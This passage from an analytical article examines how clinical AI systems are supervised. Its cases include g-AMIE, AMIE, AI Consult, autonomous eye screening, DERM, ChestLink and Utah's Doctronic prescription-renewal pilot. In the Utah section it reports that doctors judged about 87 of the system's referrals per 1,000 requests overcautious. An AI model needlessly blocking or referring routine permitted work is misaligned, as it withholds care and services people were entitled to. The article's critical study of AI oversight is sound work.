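The reviewing doctors' edits improved the diagnoses in only four of g-AMIE's 60 cases and made them worse in 13. They improved the diagnoses in 12 of the early-career doctors' cases and ten of the other clinicians'. Vedadi and colleagues suggest this may be regression towards the mean, since g-AMIE's drafts started out better and had more room to get worse. The raters also thought the reviewers had failed to edit g-AMIE's message appropriately in 43.3 percent of cases.

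The review still improved the follow-up recommendations, and the doctors consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up or misremembered. In one note, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and treated its absence as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. A reviewer can find the pain in the transcript if the patient mentioned it, but if g-AMIE never asked and the patient never brought it up, the transcript won't show that the note is wrong.

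Review took about 40 percent less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. Some of that saving might disappear if reviewers spent longer looking for missing questions. In interviews, several reviewers wanted more ways to contact the patient directly.

Unlike the other system, g-AMIE imitates radiology's separation of reading from care. It collects the evidence, and a doctor interprets it later without meeting the patient. However, g-AMIE also chooses its questions to test its own provisional diagnoses. If those are wrong, it may collect the wrong evidence and then draw a reasonable conclusion from it. The ultrasound software that guides a nurse's probe has a similar problem, but it doesn't also write the diagnosis.

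The experiment couldn't show how often this would happen with real patients. The actors' cases had known answers, and a real patient may have an important symptom that isn't on anyone's list. The reviewers also saw g-AMIE's conclusions before recording their own, so the study doesn't show how independently they judged. A hospital could test this by giving some reviewers only the transcript at first. All the researchers worked for Alphabet (Google's parent company) or its subsidiaries.

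### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Brodeur and colleagues later tried another version of AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults used it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, it gave patients possible diagnoses before any doctor had approved them, as topics to discuss at the appointment. A doctor watched each conversation live and could stop it. The doctor or nurse practitioner who saw the patient received the transcript and a summary.

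The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. They spoke up three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming. With only 100 conversations, a true rate of three or four serious problems per 100 would still be compatible with no stops. The clinic had also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, and the patients knew that a doctor was watching.

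This arrangement restores the check that g-AMIE lacked, because a clinician examines the patient before deciding on treatment. But in 16 of the 60 surveys clinicians completed, they said they hadn't had a chance to look at the AI's transcript or summary before the appointment. When they had, they usually found it helpful, and in 57 percent of those cases they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

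A change in behaviour could mean better care or automation bias. Several supervising doctors worried that clinicians would rely on AMIE too much or stick too closely to its first suggestion. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE led to better or worse decisions.

AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointment, and its first suggestion was right for 55. Three doctors determined the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later. In 52 cases, no test had confirmed it, so it often came from the judgment of the clinician who saw the patient. That clinician may have read AMIE's list first. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in these 52 cases, which could be because it influenced the clinician or because the diagnoses were easier.

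In AMIE's internal reasoning, uncertainty fell by a similar amount during the conversation whether its final list was right or wrong. A reviewer therefore could not use a confidence score based on that uncertainty to identify which interviews had gone in the wrong direction.

Patients trusted AMIE less than actors had in earlier studies. Fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential, and fewer than half felt that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Most would still use it again, and their general attitude to AI improved. But a patient, unlike an actor following a script, may leave out a drug habit or a pregnancy if they doubt that the conversation is private.

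Live supervision also takes a lot of time. One doctor watched the patient type and another clinician saw the patient afterwards, so the study probably used more clinician time than an ordinary visit. Other companies use different compromises. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan. A doctor must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. At K Health, an online clinic, a chatbot conducts the first interview, then a clinician reviews the transcript and talks to the patient.

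### AI that checks the clinician in Nairobi

Penda's software, AI Consult, reverses the roles. A clinician examines the patient and writes the record, and a language model (GPT-4o) checks the record in the background. The software shows green if the model finds no concern, yellow for optional advice and red for a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can still overrule it.

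With AI Consult, the person who makes the decision stays with the patient throughout, so reading isn't separated from care. It is closer to the safety net in German breast screening, where the radiologist judged the mammogram first and the software then warned her about a suspicious area. The clinician's first judgment is independent, but AI Consult also comments on the history before she has chosen a diagnosis, so its advice can influence what she does next.

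In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. The study compares 20,589 visits with the software and 18,990 without it. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 39,849, but the two groups add up to 39,579.) A panel of 108 doctors looked for errors in the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which group each visit belonged to.

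The paper reports the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits per error avoided. Together, these imply roughly the following error rates for the main study period.

| Type of error | Per 100 visits without AI Consult | Per 100 visits with it | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28 | 19 | 32% |
| Tests | 35 | 31 | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35 | 29 | 16% |
| Treatment | 57 | 49 | 13% |

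These improvements are useful, but about half of the visits with AI Consult still contained a treatment error by the panel's standard. Pairs of doctors on the panel often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their scores for agreement beyond chance were between 0.22 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The doctors on the panel could see only the records, so they had the same problem as someone reviewing a g-AMIE transcript. A clinician who asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer would look the same as one who never asked. By the end of the study, notes written with AI Consult were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 without it. Some of the large fall in history errors may therefore come from better notes rather than better questions, though better notes are still useful to the next clinician.

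The panel still found diagnostic errors in 20.5 percent of visits that ended with a green light for diagnosis, and treatment errors in 33.6 percent of those that ended with a green light for treatment. Like an unmarked scan, a green light could make a clinician less careful, but the study didn't measure whether it did.

AI Consult had no clear effect on diagnosis or treatment until Penda worked on how its clinicians used it. In the first month, errors in taking histories were 16.7 percent lower with the software, and errors in choosing tests were 13.8 percent lower. But diagnostic errors were only 6.4 percent lower and treatment errors 4.3 percent lower, and both differences could be due to chance. Clinicians often left serious (red) warnings unresolved, partly because the software was slow. Some wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda made the software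 faster, coached clinicians to write during the visit, and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20 percent, compared with 40 percent in the comparison group. A clinic that copied only the software would lack support factors such as the coaching and the feedback.

Visits took longer as well, with a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0. Some of that time went into responding to warnings. At a clinic with a queue outside, three more minutes per patient could mean some people don't see a clinician that day.

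Red warnings on the first attempt also became less common among clinicians with AI Consult, falling from 45 percent of visits at the start to 35 percent by the end. There was no such fall in the other group. Korom and colleagues think the software taught clinicians to avoid mistakes, which would be the opposite of deskilling. But clinicians may also have learned to write notes that didn't trigger warnings. To tell the difference, Penda would have to switch the software off for a while and examine how clinicians treat patients without it.

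The study found no clear benefit in how patients felt. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, and only about 39 percent of patients answered the follow-up call. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference this small, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, researchers would need

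$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.043 \times 0.957 + 0.038 \times 0.962)}{(0.043 - 0.038)^2} \approx 24{,}400$$

patients in each group to answer, about three times as many as did. They would need even more if some clinicians' patients generally do better than others'.

Patients' reports can also be misleading. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 percent) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3 percent). They may have been satisfied because they got the medicine they expected. A clinician who follows a correct warning and withholds an antibiotic also has to persuade the patient, which AI Consult can't do for her.

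Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found no case where the AI's advice had caused harm. In three of the reports, AI Consult couldn't have helped because nobody had recorded the necessary details or the patient had left early. Each group had one report of a death that following red warnings might have prevented. In the group without access to AI Consult, the clinician couldn't see the warnings. In the group with access, the patient was an infant with low oxygen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse it.

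### Psychotherapy and psychological assessment

Psychotherapy is harder to supervise in either of these ways. In g-AMIE's arrangement, the AI can ask questions safely because a doctor reviews any advice before the patient receives it. But in therapy the conversation is the treatment, so if someone describes a suicidal thought and the chatbot responds badly, the response has already affected them by the time a psychologist reads the transcript.

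Some developers therefore supervise during or soon after the conversation. According to Brodeur and colleagues, staff monitor all the responses of Therabot, a mental health chatbot, and contact the patient if they see an inappropriate response or an immediate danger. Brodeur and colleagues also say that studies of similar systems have reported few interventions. That is reassuring only if staff notice most problems, because staff who miss problems would also intervene rarely.

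A clinic also can't keep mental health concerns out of an AI system's conversations with patients just by checking the reason for the appointment. The Boston clinic tried this, because nobody had tested AMIE on psychiatric problems, and one patient still had a mental health concern. A chatbot that takes histories in primary care needs a way to hand such patients over to a person, even if it isn't meant to treat them.

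Psychological assessment is more like radiology in some respects. If a patient fills in a questionnaire and an AI scores it, a psychologist can check the score against the answers. She can also watch a recorded interview and make her own assessment before seeing the AI's. But the patient's answers may depend on who asked, and she can't learn from the recording what the patient would have told someone else.

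There is little direct evidence on how AI affects psychologists' judgment. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, warns that they may lose diagnostic skill and follow wrong suggestions. Van Zyl presents no new data and acknowledges taking much of the evidence from other fields, including the Polish colonoscopy study and a trial of faulty language-model advice to physicians. Van Zyl calls the colonoscopy study the clearest real-world demonstration of deskilling, but that study couldn't establish that AI caused the fall in detection. Recognising a polyp is also very different from interviewing a patient.

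van Zyl also cites an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connections between brain areas, and wrote worse when they lost access to it. The paper concludes that relying on AI produces lasting changes in how people think. That goes too far for an experiment on essays, and it gives no estimate of what would happen to an experienced psychologist who uses AI for an hour a day.

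AI prompts can also divide a clinician's attention. A psychologist who watches them during a session may miss a change in the client's voice or expression. The client may also notice that she is looking at the screen and say less, which would change the evidence that both she and the AI rely on. Radiologists also have to divide their attention, but the scan stays the same when they look away.

AI-written notes could make this worse. Van Zyl cites reviews in which AI note-taking software left things out, attributed statements to the wrong person and added things that nobody had said. A psychologist who was in the room can correct such mistakes if she still remembers the session, but a supervisor who reads only the note can't, and may think it is thorough because it is long.

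A clinic could measure how much a distant reviewer misses. With patients' consent, it could record ordinary sessions and ask the therapist to write down her assessment of each patient's suicide risk. Other psychologists would then assess the same patients' risk, some from the AI's note, some from the transcript and some from the video. If those who watched the video agreed with the therapist much more often than those who read the transcript, the transcript would probably be missing something important. But the therapist can be wrong too, so the clinic would also have to follow the patients to see whose assessments were more accurate.

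## When no specialist reviews each case

Doctors reviewed every one of g-AMIE's interviews, though afterward and remotely. The lesson people most often take from radiology is that a specialist should review every case. That requires an available specialist, which many patients don't have.

System-level oversight can work without a specialist reviewing each case. In a hypothetical example, software makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. A specialist who reviews all 1,000 and catches 60 percent of the errors leaves 20 uncorrected. An auditor who checks a random 100 cases finds about five errors and leaves about 45. But suppose several months of audits show that 30 of every 50 errors come from blurred images, and the clinic stops using the software on those images. The next 1,000 cases would contain about 20 errors, the same number as with a specialist. This works only if the errors share a cause that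 someone can find and remove, and it doesn't help patients seen before the change.

### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors treat this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, most successfully when they find it early. Yet fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). Clinics can send photographs of the retina to specialists elsewhere, but *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* describes the effect on examination rates as mixed.

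IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, gives a result during an ordinary primary care visit. A staff member with about four hours of training takes two photographs of each eye. One program checks the focus, the exposure and whether the right part of the retina is visible, and alerts the operator within seconds if a photograph needs retaking. If several attempts fail, it recommends drops to widen the pupil. A second program detects bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and combines these signs into a single result. If it finds more than mild disease, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. If it doesn't, the patient returns for another test in a year. It can also report that the images aren't good enough to judge.

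Abràmoff and colleagues, some of whom worked for the developer, tested the system in ten primary care offices with the offices' own staff. Expert photographers took more detailed images of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre graded those images. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2 percent and its specificity 90.7 percent. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97 percent on a laboratory dataset, where experts had graded the same photographs the software analysed.

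These results led the FDA to authorise IDx-DR in 2018 as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Specialists are also an imperfect benchmark. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who looked directly into patients' eyes had average sensitivities of 33, 34 and 73 percent against the same grading standard.

### Missed cases and needless referrals

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people with usable photographs, and 10 percent of them have more than mild disease. With the trial's sensitivity and specificity, the results would be:

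| | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refers the patient | 87 | 84 | 171 |
| Software doesn't refer the patient | 13 | 816 | 829 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A specialist examines all 171 patients the software refers, so the roughly half who are referred needlessly have an unnecessary eye examination but not unnecessary treatment. The other 829 patients, including the 13 whom the software missed, get no case-level oversight. Given the uncertainty in the trial's sensitivity, the number missed could plausibly be between 9 and 18.

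Most of the 13 would probably have less advanced disease. In the trial, the software detected all 16 people with the most advanced form, in which abnormal new blood vessels grow, but it missed three of the 19 whose detailed scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. The next yearly test may catch patients the software missed, though it may miss the same eye again for the same reason.

Whether the clinic finds more disease than before depends on what patients do next. If half of the 1,000 used to visit an eye specialist, and the specialist found every case, 50 people got a diagnosis. If the software replaces those visits, at least

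$$\frac{50}{87.2} = 57\%$$

of the people it correctly refers have to keep their appointments to match that. A clinic that buys the software without helping patients to get those appointments could end up finding less disease.

The photographs may also show diseases that the software isn't looking for. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, which can be a sign of glaucoma, another cause of blindness. The software didn't refer six of them, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had glaucoma. A specialist looking at the same photographs might have noticed the enlarged hollow. But a patient who would otherwise have had no eye examination is no worse off.

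### The controls that replace review

The FDA authorised IDx-DR only for adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. A clinic has to check these criteria before it takes a photograph, much as a radiology department uses routing rules to keep unsuitable scans away from its software. The image-quality check partly replaces a specialist, who would refuse to read a blurred photograph. In the trial, 33 of 852 people got no result because of poor images. Ten of those 33 had more than mild disease, so a clinic that sent such patients home would miss more cases than the table shows.

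If the developer lowered the referral threshold, the software would miss fewer than 13 people in 1,000 but send more than 84 healthy ones to a specialist. Where specialists are scarce, those extra referrals could delay care for people who need it.

The manufacturer also accepts contractual liability for the system's errors, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. This gives the company a reason to keep errors rare, but it doesn't reveal the errors that occur. For example, a patient who loses some sight three years after a normal result may never connect the loss to that result.

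Later results show that the approach can reach more people. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed eye screening to 100 percent in the randomised ACCESS trial. The review also reports that another system, EyeArt, had a sensitivity of 95.7 percent on 30,405 screening episodes in England. It notes that removing the clinician also removes the continual feedback her corrections would provide. As with moles that nobody biopsies, a clinic learns about missed cases only if someone examines a sample of the patients it didn't refer.

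The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used the system, and competitors have followed. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three prospective studies of one competing system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Several of those researchers work for the developer of AEYE-DS.

The products also keep changing. LumineticsGo, a newer version of LumineticsCore, works with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one photograph of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study at eight primary care practices, funded by the developer. The new study was necessary because the 2018 trial can't show how well the software works when it sees less of the retina.

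### Moles and normal chest X-rays

In England, a family doctor who suspects skin cancer can refer the patient urgently to a hospital. DERM, an AI tool made by the British company Skin Analytics, analyses magnified photographs of the suspicious spot. If DERM classes the spot as harmless, the hospital can discharge the patient without a dermatologist reviewing the case. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, recommended DERM for three years on condition that the company and hospitals collect more evidence. One open question was how well DERM works on black and brown skin.

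DERM's patients differ from those in diabetic eye screening because a doctor has already worried about the spot and asked for a specialist's opinion. If the software wrongly discharges someone with a melanoma, that person may have lost a dermatologist's examination that would have found it. But dermatologists have long waiting lists, and if discharging harmless cases lets them see other patients weeks earlier, the software could still help patients overall. NICE's condition makes sense because judging the overall effect requires measuring both missed melanomas and waiting times.

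Radiology also has an autonomous product, ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit. In 2022 it received European certification to report, without a radiologist, chest X-rays that it classifies as normal. Radiologists report the rest.

The threshold matters even more here than in eye screening. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 chest X-rays are normal. With a strict threshold for clearing X-rays, the software might clear 150, one of them abnormal, while with a looser threshold it might clear 350, ten of them abnormal. The looser threshold saves more than twice as much work but misses ten times as many patients. A hospital would also need to know how many of those ten its radiologists would have missed.

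"Normal" is also a much broader claim on a chest X-ray than in diabetic eye screening. IDx-DR looks for one disease, and a negative result doesn't mean the eye is healthy. To call a chest X-ray normal, software has to rule out pneumonia, a collapsed lung, a tumour, a broken rib and many other conditions, some of them rare. A trial can measure how often the software misses the common ones, but even a large trial would include only a handful of cases of a condition that affects one patient in 10,000.

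### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In October 2025, the US state of Utah agreed to let a company called Doctronic test an AI system that renews prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system looks up her latest prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

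The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages of review, moving from oversight of individual cases to oversight of the whole system. A newer pilot by Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams and gels from photographs of the face, follows a similar plan. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports the pilot's numbers.

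| | A doctor reviews before the pharmacy gets the prescription | A doctor reviews every case afterwards | A doctor reviews a monthly sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (original plan) | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10 percent |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10 percent |

The Doctronic system has not yet worked autonomously, though press reports often describe it that way. A doctor still has to approve every prescription renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian report from October.

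TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results the state published for the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, the system recommended about 720 renewals, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 655 of them. In the other 65, the doctor wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. The system referred the remaining 280 requests to a doctor, and doctors considered about 87 of those referrals overcautious. If the pilot had reached its second stage, the 65 disputed renewals would have gone to a pharmacy before any doctor saw them.

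Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a more favourable figure. A second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals, and at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of the 720 cases. Both doctors questioned the other 22 or so. But reviewing only the disputed cases can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. To treat both kinds of disagreement equally, Doctronic would also have to send a sample of the 655 accepted renewals to a second doctor, who might object to some of them.

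Even a high agreement rate wouldn't show that the renewals were safe. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and, like g-AMIE's reviewers, they judged the information the AI had collected. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is reassuring only if the reviewers are usually right. The state has started an independent evaluation.

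In April 2026 the medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient and adjust the treatment. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, a system that asks eight sets of questions could be more careful than current practice. Both claims may be true, because clinicians may often skip the reassessment that the board thinks a renewal should include.

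The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), stressed that a doctor reviews every renewal in the first stage, but this doesn't answer the objection to the later stages. The state refused to suspend the pilot but tightened its conditions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic now needs 250 reviewed prescriptions in each group of medicines, and the office's approval, before that group can move to the second stage. Previously, 250 prescriptions in total were enough. The list had about 190 medicines, so doctors could have reviewed an average of little more than one prescription for each.

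The state also removed two medicines, one of them flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Reviewing 250 prescriptions still can't rule out rare harm. If doctors find no serious errors in them, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 1.2 percent.

Under Nolla's agreement, the app can advance only if it agrees with the reviewing physicians on at least 95 percent of prescriptions and never misses a reason to refuse the medicine, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The state has to specify which kind of agreement counts, because Doctronic's system would fail the 95 percent test by the measure that gives it 91 percent and pass by the one that gives it 97. One hundred patients is also a small sample. If physicians would agree with only 90 percent of the app's prescriptions over the long run, the app would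 still have about a 6 percent chance of reaching 95 out of 100.

Acne creams are a sensible place to start, because their likely side effects are dryness and peeling. If a doctor finds a mistake in a weekly review, the patient can stop using the cream. Doctronic's original list also includes apixaban, which prevents blood clots. A patient who keeps taking it after developing a bleeding ulcer could die before anyone reviews the renewal. The office says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. That would be a reason to move apixaban to the second stage much later than an allergy pill, if at all.

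Pharmacists remain a check at every stage. They know which renewals come from the AI and can send any of them to a Doctronic physician, but they have access to much less of the patient's history than the system has.

Responsibility also works differently in Utah than in eye screening. Every prescription carries a physician's name, even if no physician has read it. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, wrote that the contract left Doctronic's accountability for injuries unclear. The office now says companies in its pilots must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and can't broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use. Mello also worried that vendors could significantly change an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received.

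Nobody knows yet whether patients benefit. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit. Doctronic's first year ended in October 2026. The office can extend the pilot by up to two years, and its FAQ that month still described the decision as pending.

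### The dispute over replacing radiologists

On 25 March 2026, Mitchell Katz, chief executive of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a panel that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if regulators allowed it. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports that he wanted AI to read mammograms and X-rays first and radiologists to check only the abnormal ones. He expected major savings and better access to breast screening. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, said this would be a "game-changer".

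David Lubarsky, chief executive of another New York hospital group, said the AI his hospitals use for mammograms was "actually better than human beings", though Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes the remark to Katz. Lubarsky said that for women without a high risk of breast cancer, a negative result is wrong only about three times in 10,000.

That number is less impressive than it sounds. If 60 women in 10,000 have cancer, software that called every mammogram normal would be wrong about only those 60. The number also depends on the length of follow-up. In Sweden's MASAI trial, about 16 women in 10,000 developed an interval cancer even though radiologists had read every mammogram with AI. Lubarsky's figure is a fifth of that, so it may leave out many cancers that appear later.

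Radiologists responded angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that reading by AI alone would immediately lead to patient harm and death, and that hospitals are happy to cut costs at patients' expense as long as it's legal. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Doctors Council (2026), a union for physicians in Katz's hospitals, said it welcomes technology that strengthens physicians' judgment but not technology that replaces it.

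For screening mammograms, Suhail's prediction goes further than the evidence. PRAIM's researchers estimated that cancer detection would hardly have fallen if radiologists had not read the mammograms the software tagged as normal, but they were still waiting for data on interval cancers. Katz goes too far about the rest of radiology, because most products detect a single finding in one type of image. A hospital can't use them to decide that an abdominal CT is normal.

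Katz's plan has the same structure as diabetic eye screening, in which a specialist sees only the patients whom the software flags. But the women in his hospitals already have a radiologist reading their mammograms, so any cancer she would have found but the software misses is a new harm. Wider access to screening could still outweigh that harm. In an invented example, 60 of 10,000 women have breast cancer. Radiologists who read every mammogram with AI find 51 of the cancers, and those who read only the flagged mammograms find 48. If the cheaper arrangement saves enough to screen another 1,000 women with the same risk, it finds about 53 cancers in total.

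Three women in the original group would then be diagnosed later so that about five in the new group could be diagnosed earlier. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is fair. If the hospital spends the savings on something other than screening, the three cancers are still missed and nobody is diagnosed earlier.

### Lessons for radiology

The American College of Radiology (ACR) describes IDx-DR as support for the clinician's judgment, which is partly right. A specialist examines every patient IDx-DR refers, and the primary care doctor gets information she couldn't get by looking into the eye herself. But IDx-DR doesn't refer 829 patients in 1,000, and no clinician judges their photographs. For them, the software replaces a specialist's reading or provides one where there would have been none.

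ACR's article makes a similar claim about dermatology, that AI helps to triage harmless spots but doesn't make final diagnoses. But if a hospital discharges a patient because DERM classed her mole as harmless, that triage is her final diagnosis unless she comes back.

The article also recommends feeding radiologists' corrections back into the software, and cites AI Consult in Nairobi as a model. But diagnosis and treatment there clearly improved only after Penda coached its clinicians, which is better evidence for training clinicians than for retraining software.

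The ACR's advice on testing is more useful. The ACR wants radiology AI to go through prospective trials like the one for IDx-DR, which tested the software in the offices where it would be used, with the staff who would operate it. Sensitivity fell from 97 percent in the laboratory to 87 percent in those offices, which shows why such trials matter. Radiology could also copy the rule that the software gives no result when images are too poor. The tool in Nina Kottler's example, which often fails if the patient moved, would be much less worrying if it gave no result for blurred scans.

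To test Katz's proposal in this way, a hospital could run the software while radiologists continued to read every mammogram, and record the cancers they found on mammograms the software would have cleared. It would then follow all the women for two years to count the interval cancers. If the radiologists found almost no cancers that the software had missed, it would be hard to justify having them read those mammograms. If they found many, the hospital would know how much their review contributed before deciding whether to end it.

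Higher payments helped spread early mammography software before anyone had shown that it helped patients, and the same could happen with autonomous software. In July 2026 Medicare proposed a separate payment category for clinical software, which would cover AI for diabetic retinopathy. Holland & Knight warns that paying per use could increase use and spending without a clear link to results, since running autonomous software on one more patient costs very little.

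## Moving hospital and professional frameworks beyond radiology

Before a hospital lets software clear mammograms on its own, someone has to run a trial, review the results and have the authority to switch the software off. Radiology's professional societies have written down who should do this work and how. Other departments could use these documents, but some requirements make sense only for people who read images.

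### What the radiology societies have written

*Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen, Kottler and colleagues, 2024) gives the joint advice of five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. The societies advise hospitals to consider testing a tool on their own patients before using it, and to repeat the test whenever the software or equipment changes. In one case, an update to a breast-screening product changed the recall rate so much that the product's threshold needed recalibrating. The societies also advise hospitals to decide in advance whom to notify when a tool fails and how staff will work during the investigation.

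In June 2024 the American College of Radiology (ACR) started the ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI (ARCH-AI), a programme that departments can join. ACR (2024) calls it the first national quality assurance programme for AI in radiology facilities. A department needs a governance group with members from several professions and an inventory of its AI tools. It must also meet security requirements, review tools before choosing them, document their uses and staff training, monitor performance, and join the Assess-AI registry. According to the ACR, the department attests that it does all this and receives a badge to display in its waiting room. The University Hospital of Bern became the first participant outside the United States in January 2026, as The Cancer Letter's *ACR names University Hospital of Bern first international ARCH AI Site* (2026) reports.

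The badge is weak evidence of good oversight, because a department can truthfully attest that it monitors its tools and still miss most of their errors. Formal accreditation, a stricter scheme, may follow. The ACR's council is expected to approve it in spring 2027, according to a paper cited in AuntMinnie's *SIIM*.

The council approved a practice parameter for imaging AI at ACR's 2026 annual meeting. The college wrote it with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). It applies to software that analyses images and to generative AI that the FDA doesn't regulate, but not to AI that runs only inside a scanner, so it doesn't cover a fault in the software that reconstructs a CT image.

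In the parameter, the ACR recommends that anyone who wants a new tool find a clinical champion, a clinician who presents the request to the governance group but doesn't sit on it. Developers shouldn't take part in decisions about their own products. The practice should agree on what counts as acceptable performance before it tests a tool, so that nobody can lower the standard after seeing the results. The practice may also track how often each doctor overrides the AI, much as Kottler does. The ACR describes the parameter as an educational tool and not a legal standard of care, so doctors can depart from it if they have good reasons.

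All of this advice comes from expert consensus. The recommendations are sensible, but consensus can't show that hospitals that follow them miss fewer AI errors.

### Which requirements depend on imaging

Most of the requirements combine a job that any department could do with an assumption that may hold only in radiology.

| Requirement | What any specialty could use | What radiology can take for granted |
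|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of every tool, with its version, purpose and contact person | Standard image formats for routing cases to the right tool |
| Local testing | Standards agreed in advance, then a test on the department's own patients | Stored images and written reports to test against |
| Named owner | A clinical champion and a governance group | Doctors who can interpret the images unaided |
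| Checking the input | Someone who makes sure the data suit the software | Technologists and medical physicists who look after the scanners |
| Monitoring | Regular reports on performance | Radiologists who already report the finding the AI looks for |
| Withdrawal | Someone with the authority to switch the tool off | Staff who can do the work without it |

An inventory of tools is the easiest part of these frameworks to apply in other specialties. In September 2022, California's attorney general began writing to hospital chief executives to ask for a list of all the commercial decision-making tools they used in clinical decision support (Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, 2024). A hospital needs no radiology experience to make such a list, and one that can't make it is unlikely to be able to supervise the tools.

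Whether radiology's approach to withdrawing AI software works elsewhere depends on whether staff can do the task without it. If a radiology department switches off its nodule software, radiologists read the scans as they did before. Brady and colleagues warn that this may stop working if radiologists lose the skill through disuse. A primary care office that switches off its diabetic eye software has nobody who can read the photographs, so its patients go back to waiting for an eye specialist. The office needs a plan for those patients before it buys the software, while a radiology department can more easily do without such a plan.

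The parameter depends most on radiology in its definition of a "qualified end-user", a licensed practitioner who can interpret the images without the AI and judge whether its output is valid. The ACR recommends that only such people use the software. A radiologist using a nodule detector qualifies, but a family doctor using autonomous eye-screening software doesn't. Neither does a cardiologist using AI that detects a weakly pumping heart from an ECG, because the cardiologist can't tell from the tracing whether the AI is right. If other specialties adopted the rule unchanged, they would have to give up some of their most useful software, which is valuable because it does what the clinician can't.

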